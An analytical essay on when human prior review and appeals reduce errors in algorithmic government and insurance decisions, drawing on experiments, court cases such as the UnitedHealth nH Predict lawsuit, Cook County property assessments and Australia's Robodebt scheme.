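A person doing prior review either confirms the system's output or overrides it with a different decision. An override can correct a mistake or create one, so review reduces errors only if it corrects more mistakes than it creates.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

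*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The left side is the share of all outputs in which the reviewer removes an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer adds one. The table shows the highest *f* at which a reviewer who catches half of the errors removes at least as many as they add.

| System error rate (*e*) | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Correct outputs per 10,000 | Break-even *f* |
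|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 8,000 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 250 | 9,500 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5% |

The more accurate the system, the more careful the reviewer has to be, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs would improve a system with an error rate above about 5.7% and make a more accurate one worse.

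Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. Someone who overrides at random changes the same share of correct and incorrect outputs, so *h* equals *f* and the condition becomes *e* > 50%. Random overrides therefore help only if the system is wrong more often than right.

The override rate alone is not enough to determine *h* or *f*. The benefits agency's clerk who confirmed 99% of denials caught at most 5% of the errors. To estimate both shares, the agency would have to reinvestigate a sample of the denials the clerk confirmed and a sample of those the clerk changed.

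The inequality counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. If leaving a system's error in place does *k* times as much harm as a reviewer's new error, the condition becomes *k* × *e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, and the break-even *f* is *k* times as high. A claimant can lose her home after a wrong denial, while a wrong override pays someone who does not qualify. If the first is five times as bad, a reviewer of a system with a 5% error rate can wrongly change up to about 13% of correct denials before the review does more harm than good. The break-even *f* falls when the reviewer's new errors are the more harmful ones. When a judge reviews recommendations to release defendants, for example, a wrong override jails someone needlessly. If that is twice as bad as a mistaken release, the break-even *f* is halved. A system that recommends both release and detention needs a separate calculation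 for each.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers *h*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. London police made commission errors when they judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites this case, along with research showing that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

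The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. This unwarranted distrust raises *f*. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns tasks whose answer people could find, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, while most research on aversion concerns forecasts. Even excellent forecasts of who will reoffend are often wrong, so officials who use them will see many errors.

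People can also trust inaccurate outputs and distrust accurate ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than intervening at random.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) describes one of the first controlled experiments on how people use risk assessments. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, participants who saw the algorithm's recommendation predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also report that the advice lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, though its effect differed by race among high-risk defendants.

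Later experiments with other tasks produced much the same ranking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

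An agency that relies on its staff and is thinking of giving them a tool should compare staff using the tool with staff working alone. An agency that has a working system and wants to know whether a reviewer would improve it should compare the system and reviewer together with the system alone. The losses appear in this second comparison when the system is more accurate than the reviewer.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much depends on the reviewer. It used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy across different tasks.

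| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks, the AI was wrong 27% of the time (*e*). To raise accuracy on the bird task to 90%, people had to correct at least 17 of every 27 AI mistakes, so *h*, the share of mistakes they corrected, was at least 63%. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least four more answers per hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

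Most of these experiments used older AI, but the pattern is the same with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. In both analyses the effects varied enormously between experiments, so the averages poorly predict the effect at any particular agency.

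### Caseworkers who noticed wrong scores

The best-known evidence for prior review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The riskiest cases carry a "mandatory" flag, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

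De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that hotline workers saw with the correct ones, using data on 11,802 referrals. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. The hotline workers had evidently noticed many serious cases that the tool had underrated.

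They were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried a mandatory flag and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and nearly a third of the correct ones, which is a modest difference. These figures cannot be used directly in the inequality, because a "correct" flag here only means that the software calculated it properly. A worker might have had a good reason not to investigate, such as a recent visit to the same family.

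The workers also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but their investigation rate for cases that the correct score would have flagged rose from 58% to 71%.

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues found that workers' judgement in the same county narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%, as Lee and colleagues report. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, possibly because the score gave them a benchmark to use in place of stereotypes. The two studies suggest that people and tools can offset each other's biases, but a smaller gap does not prove that agencies investigated the right families.

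### Judges who override

Judges have mostly done worse than caseworkers at catching an algorithm's errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in accuracy and fairness.

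The judges knew things the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the two groups used such information differently. The successful judges were much less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict misconduct. This evidence is only suggestive, because the successful group included only about six of the study's 62 judges.

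Albright (2023) compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed. The recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges more often overrode lenient recommendations for Black defendants and imposed harsher conditions. The judges' review therefore added a disparity that following the recommendations would have avoided.

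Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia shows that judges sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than its accuracy. Higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower ones to shorter sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think the defendant should get a shorter sentence because of their age. Under the inequality, that override would count as a mistake if reoffending were the only measure of success. Other overrides are harder to defend, since Black defendants received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied. The tool did not improve public safety as its designers had expected.

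The first randomised trial in a court, held in Dane County, found that showing the judge the PSA's recommendations made no significant difference to either kind of error. The judge's decisions agreed with about 70% of the recommendations whether or not the judge saw them, so the agreement is not evidence of influence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not show judges relying on them too much. The first conclusion seems sound for the few, mostly American, tools that researchers have studied well. The second is less secure, because frequent overrides show that judges do not follow every recommendation, but they might still follow the wrong ones.

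### An admissions office and a simulated parole board

Researchers can rarely vary the advice that officials receive in real cases, because deliberately showing an official a worse score would be unfair to the person being assessed. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem at a selective American university by building two models of similar accuracy and randomly choosing which one's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. The models' scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of applicants.

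Among those applicants, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and they apparently did not let an arbitrary difference between models decide many cases. But the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about one point, which would increase an applicant's chances by a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The experiment also cannot show whether officers corrected mistakes, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

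*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people about an AI's bias makes their decisions fairer. The researchers asked 48 Americans without legal training to decide 8 parole cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. They simulated the advice to be right exactly half the time. Participants' accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout, so the useless advice did little damage. They agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, an insignificant difference.

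The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates fell from 26.6 points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with AI and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between men and women fell in a similar way. Much of this could be chance, because Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap regardless of direction, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of questions. But the observed gaps are so close to those expected by chance that the study is weak evidence that the charts reduce bias.

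### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials can override the system, understand it and weigh all relevant information. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe and shifting blame from the leaders who adopted a system to the junior staff who operate it.

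One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

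Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. Such guidance encourages staff to disagree regularly, which the inequality shows can be harmful. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and staff override 5% of 10,000 outputs, at most 100 of the 500 overrides can be right, and the other 400 or more are new errors. He argues that an algorithm that needs many overrides should be improved or abandoned.

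He proposes making institutional oversight, rather than human oversight, the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and democratic bodies had approved it.

The evidence supports Green's objection to assuming that review works, but it does not show that review always fails. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, and his proposal would allow prior review wherever an agency can show that it helps.

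### Why the results differ

**Private information** is probably the most important difference. A reviewer who has only the system's inputs must judge the same facts better than it did. Allegheny's workers also had access to the call itself and could open the original records, which were still correct when the score was not. The benefits agency could give its reviewers a similar advantage by letting them phone a claimant's employer about missing wages. But extra information helps only people who know how to use it, and the judges who gave too much weight to an out-of-state address did not.

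Time limits how much information a reviewer can use. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

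Reviewers also respond to incentives other than accuracy. Albright's results are consistent with judges granting lenient bail more readily because a recommendation would shield them from blame if the defendant offended. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that public scrutiny did not improve judges' decisions. Just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. In Allegheny, overriding a mandatory flag took more effort than accepting it because it required a supervisor's approval, which may be one reason workers let many false alarms stand.

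Training in the underlying work may matter more than training in the tool. Allegheny's workers had learned to read case files before they had a score. Explanations of an algorithm's output are a less dependable aid. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect. The 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not be the cause.

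Repeated exposure to a tool can change how well reviewers catch its errors. They may become complacent, grow tired of alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when the system is reliable. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They treat a tool's overall effect as the sum of the immediate effect of first using it and the habituation effect of having used it before. If a tool initially prevents four errors per hundred decisions but habituation later adds six, the agency ends up with two more errors per hundred than it would have had without the tool, even though a short trial would have supported buying it.

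Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is how people who have worked with a tool perform after it is removed, compared with people who never had it. Allegheny's experienced workers could recognise a wrong score partly because they had once done the job without scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

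## Who appeals, and how many errors appeals correct

Prior review covers every decision, but appeals can correct only the errors that someone challenges, so the number they correct depends largely on who appeals.

### Four links in a chain

For an appeal to correct an error, the affected person has to learn of the decision, suspect that it is wrong and file a challenge. A reviewer then has to recognise the error. Some cases drop out at each step, so the share of errors that appeals correct is a product:

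share corrected = (share who learn of the decision) × (share who suspect an error) × (share who file) × (share whose reviewer recognises the error),

where each factor counts only the people who completed the previous step.

Suppose 80% of wrongly denied claimants read and understand the denial letter, half of those suspect a mistake, and a quarter of that half appeal. Then 10% of wrongly denied claimants appeal. If reviewers recognise 90% of the errors in those cases, appeals correct 9% of all wrong denials. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 10%, but if half of the claimants who suspect a mistake appealed, it would double to 18%.

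At the benefits agency with 10,000 denials, 2,000 of them wrong, 200 wrongly denied claimants therefore appeal. Suppose that 1% of the 8,000 correctly denied claimants, or 80 people, appeal too. Reviewers reverse 180 of the 200 wrong denials and mistakenly reverse eight of the 80 correct ones. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, is therefore 188 out of 280, or 67%. But 1,820 wrong denials remain, and the agency now pays eight people who do not qualify.

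Appeals make good use of staff time. At fifteen minutes a file, the 280 appeals take 70 hours and correct about 2.6 errors an hour. Prior review of all 10,000 denials would take 2,500 hours, and a reviewer who caught half of the errors would correct 0.4 an hour. Appeals correct more errors an hour because wrongly denied claimants are ten times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones. However, hiring more appeals staff would not help the 1,800 wrongly denied claimants who never file.

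### What an overturn rate leaves out

An overturn rate of 67% might suggest that the agency gets most of its denials wrong, or that its appeals work well. Neither is true here. Let *W* be the number of wrong denials and *C* the number of correct ones. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of each that people appeal, and *r* and *s* the shares of those appeals in which reviewers reverse the denial. Then

overturn rate = (*W* × *a* × *r* + *C* × *b* × *s*) / (*W* × *a* + *C* × *b*),

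share of errors corrected = *a* × *r*.

If people who were wrongly denied and people who were correctly denied both appeal five times as often, the overturn rate stays the same, but the share of errors corrected rises fivefold. The table compares four agencies that each issue 10,000 denials and whose reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong denials they see and 10% of the correct ones.

| Agency | Wrong denials | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed | Overturn rate | Share of errors corrected |
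|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2,000 | 10% | 1% | 67% | 9% |
| Everyone appeals five times as often | 2,000 | 50% | 5% | 67% | 45% |
| The system makes fewer errors | 500 | 40% | 0.84% | 67% | 36% |
| Appealing is very easy | 2,000 | 80% | 40% | 37% | 72% |

The agency with the lowest overturn rate corrects the most errors. Its appeals are easy to file, so many people whose denials were correct also appeal, which lowers the rate. An appeals office could also reach an overturn rate of 100% by reversing every denial it reviewed, whether or not the denials were correct. To find out how many errors remain, an agency has to reinvestigate a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

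### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage and require prior authorisation for many services, meaning they must approve the care in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that in 2026, 95% of members are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital. Such a stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, so most patients could not easily pay for one while they wait for an appeal.

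Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reports separate figures for nursing facility admissions in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. The last column of the table shows the share of refusals appealed multiplied by the overturn rate.

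| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, the few services that need approval, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

These figures cover denials by both staff and software, and they leave the number of wrong denials very uncertain. Suppose that every reversal in 2024 corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right. If all unappealed denials were also right, only 9.3% of denials were wrong and appeals corrected every one. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, 80.7% of denials were wrong and appeals corrected only 11.5% of the errors. The truth is probably in between, since patients and doctors are more likely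 to appeal when they have a strong case, but the overturn rate doesn't show where. HHS OIG concludes more modestly from the 95% that insurers initially refused some patients care they needed, and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern.

A reversal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the request, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked documents that the insurer needed. The patient still had to wait for care they were entitled to, but the remedy is a better way of collecting records rather than a more accurate model.

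The design of the appeal also affects the overturn rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own denial. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. If so, the higher overturn rate in Medicare Advantage partly reflects better appeals rather than worse initial decisions.

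The 67% covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7% the year before. Readers also can't calculate what share of all denials were reversed, because new federal rules require insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Appeal and overturn rates vary widely among insurers. In 2024, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and the overturn rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Overturn rates also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the same 19 insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, compared with 95% for nursing facilities. The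 initial denials for these hospitals may have been sounder, or the appeals may have been harder to win.

### What the evidence shows about nH Predict

The company naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and developed nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with past patients.

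In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, but this correction weakens a popular argument against it. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, appeals reversed 18 of every 10,000 denials,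 and we can infer almost nothing from the 90% figure about the 9,980 that nobody challenged. The inspector general found a far higher appeal rate of 18%, but that was for refusals to admit patients. UnitedHealth's reviews of the named plaintiffs concerned stays that had already begun.

UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm, nH Predict, refuses anyone care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can deny care, and the company maintains that they do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use the algorithm's estimates to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay is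 still necessary.

Even if this account is accurate, the algorithm could still influence denials by affecting when reviews happen. If it leads a coordinator to schedule a review for day 15 instead of day 25, a doctor could end coverage earlier, though the doctor's judgement may be independent. How often this changes the outcome is unknown.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the algorithm had some influence. Potter cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's reviewers and its algorithm at the same time, so the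 reviewers, the algorithm or both could have caused the increase.

The inspector general's figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict than they look. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the algorithm for prior authorisation in May 2023. If that is true, the 97% overturn rate for admission requests in June 2024 does not measure the algorithm's performance. naviHealth's denial rates were highest for long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities, at 73% and 68% of requests according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The company apparently does not use nH Predict for either kind of facility, and the court found that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that it does.

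In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A jury could find that it broke this promise without deciding whether a particular patient needed more care or how accurate the algorithm was.

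The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the algorithm's purpose and use, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, expected savings, and how the company evaluated and disciplined coordinators. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the algorithm. The order leaves the central question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for a later stage.

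UnitedHealth asked in August 2026 to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who seek damages partly on the theory that members overpaid for their insurance, argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised the defence far too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and under it the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

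### When some groups appeal more than others

Appeals can change who bears the errors as well as how many there are. Suppose the benefits agency's 2,000 wrong denials fall equally on two groups of 1,000 people, one of which appeals 15% of the time and the other 5%. If reviewers recognise 90% of errors, appeals correct 135 denials in the first group and 45 in the second, leaving 865 and 955 people wrongly denied. If the groups instead appealed 75% and 25% of the time, appeals would correct five times as many errors, leaving 325 and 775 people wrongly denied. Greater use of appeals can therefore help both groups and still widen the gap between them, in this case from 90 people to 450.

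Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is a good place to look for this effect. The county assessor estimates each home's value, and the owner's tax depends on that estimate. For years the estimates were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate. The county later replaced its simple regressions for each township and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model that had much better location data. It introduced the model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

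In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) measured the inequality by comparing each home's assessed value with its sale price. The "price slope" shows how the logarithm of that ratio changes with the logarithm of the price. It is zero if cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio, and negative if cheap homes have higher ratios. In Chicago it was about −0.43 in 2020. Over the next two years, the reform raised it by an average of 0.216 relative to the suburbs, removing about half of the inequality. This lowered the assessment of a $200,000 home by 19.4% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering that home's assessment. The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because the study compares only three areas.

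Appeals to the assessor barely changed this improvement. When Liu repeated the analysis with values after these appeals, the reform's effect on the price slope was 0.219, practically the same as before. Liu also gives a figure of 0.216 for values after a second appeal, to the county's Board of Review, but a footnote says the study does not analyse outcomes at that stage, so the first-appeal result is safer to rely on. Appeals could have undone the improvement because owners of more expensive homes appealed more often, won more often and got larger reductions. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal or have professional help, but those who did appeal got somewhat larger reductions.

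The likely explanation is that the study estimates how much the reform *changed* the inequality in Chicago relative to the suburbs. Suppose that cheap homes were over-assessed by 40% relative to expensive ones before the reform and 20% after it, and that appeals by owners of expensive homes added five percentage points in both periods. The gap after appeals would fall from 45% to 25%, so the reform would still have removed 20 points, even though appeals made the tax less equal every year. Liu's finding therefore shows that appeals did not cancel the reform's benefit, but not that the appeals were fair.

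Owners who never appeal depend on the accuracy of the initial assessment. The Chicago model reduced the average error from 40.0% to 28.0% of a home's sale price, and owners of cheap homes benefited without having to appeal.

The same model did not produce this improvement in the southern suburbs, where Liu found no detectable effect on the price slope. Prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods there nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Because the county updates assessments only every three years, the assessed values of cheap homes fell behind their prices, and some of the over-assessment disappeared before the new model arrived. Price growth then stalled in 2023, which left the new assessments too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been growing fastest. These over-assessments fell largely on cheaper neighbourhoods,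 and if owners there follow the county's general pattern, they are also among the least likely to appeal.

### Appeals by the million

Appealing is easy on online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user why and to accept complaints electronically, for free, for at least six months. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automation, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, along with indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Outsiders can calculate more from these figures than from American insurers' percentages, but they still need a reliable estimate of the errors that nobody appeals.

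Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 10 million posts in a month and that 200,000 of the removals, or 2%, are mistakes. If users appeal 5% of the mistaken removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 98,000 unjustified ones. Reviewers as accurate as those at the benefits agency would restore 9,000 posts correctly and 9,800 by mistake. The overturn rate would be only about 17%, and more than half of the reversals would be new errors.

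Reviewing the complaints for fifteen minutes each would take 27,000 hours a month, so the platform has a strong incentive to review them much faster. A quick check may be enough for a disputed holiday photograph, but it is much riskier when the post is someone's evidence of a crime or the user earns a living from the suspended account. A platform could give more time to complaints where the user stands to lose more, but it could also misjudge which complaints those are.

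## Mass errors that appeals did not stop, and how review can be designed

A successful appeal normally changes one decision. If the rule itself is at fault, the agency can repay the person who won and keep applying the rule to everyone else. During the 2010s, agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, although all three places had appeal systems.

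### Robodebt: rulings without wider effect

Australians who work while on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From July 2015, the Robodebt scheme compared these reports with annual income records from the tax office. Its software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any excess over the reported earnings as a possible overpayment. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The average is $500 a fortnight, so the software would count $500 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

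The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that compliance officers used to examine the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person and their employer for more information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the average. If they did not reply, or the department rejected their explanation, it raised a debt and could add a 10% "recovery fee". Some debts went back to 2010–11, and few people keep payslips that long. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they gave no contact number.

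The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to federal judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and the tribunal noticed the fault early. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt. He directed the department to recalculate from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. Between 2016 and 2022, 431 first-level decisions questioned averaging and about 114 accepted it. (Carney, quoted by the University of Sydney (2023), counts 220 rulings that the scheme was invalid, apparently a narrower category.)

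The scheme continued anyway. First-level hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The department neither challenged Carney's ruling nor mentioned it to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 it was advised not to challenge another decision against it, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". It justified continuing to use averaging by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

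The 431 rulings amount to about one for every 1,000 people who received a debt. The tribunal's overall overturn rate would not have exposed the problem either. Green Left's *One-third of Centrelink debt cases overturned* (2017) reports that the tribunal set aside 960 of the 2,699 benefit debts appealed since March 2016, or 36%. That figure covers every kind of benefit debt, and ordinary mistakes in individual files could have produced it.

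Outside oversight did not stop the scheme either. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The government did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful. Recipients began a class action the same month.

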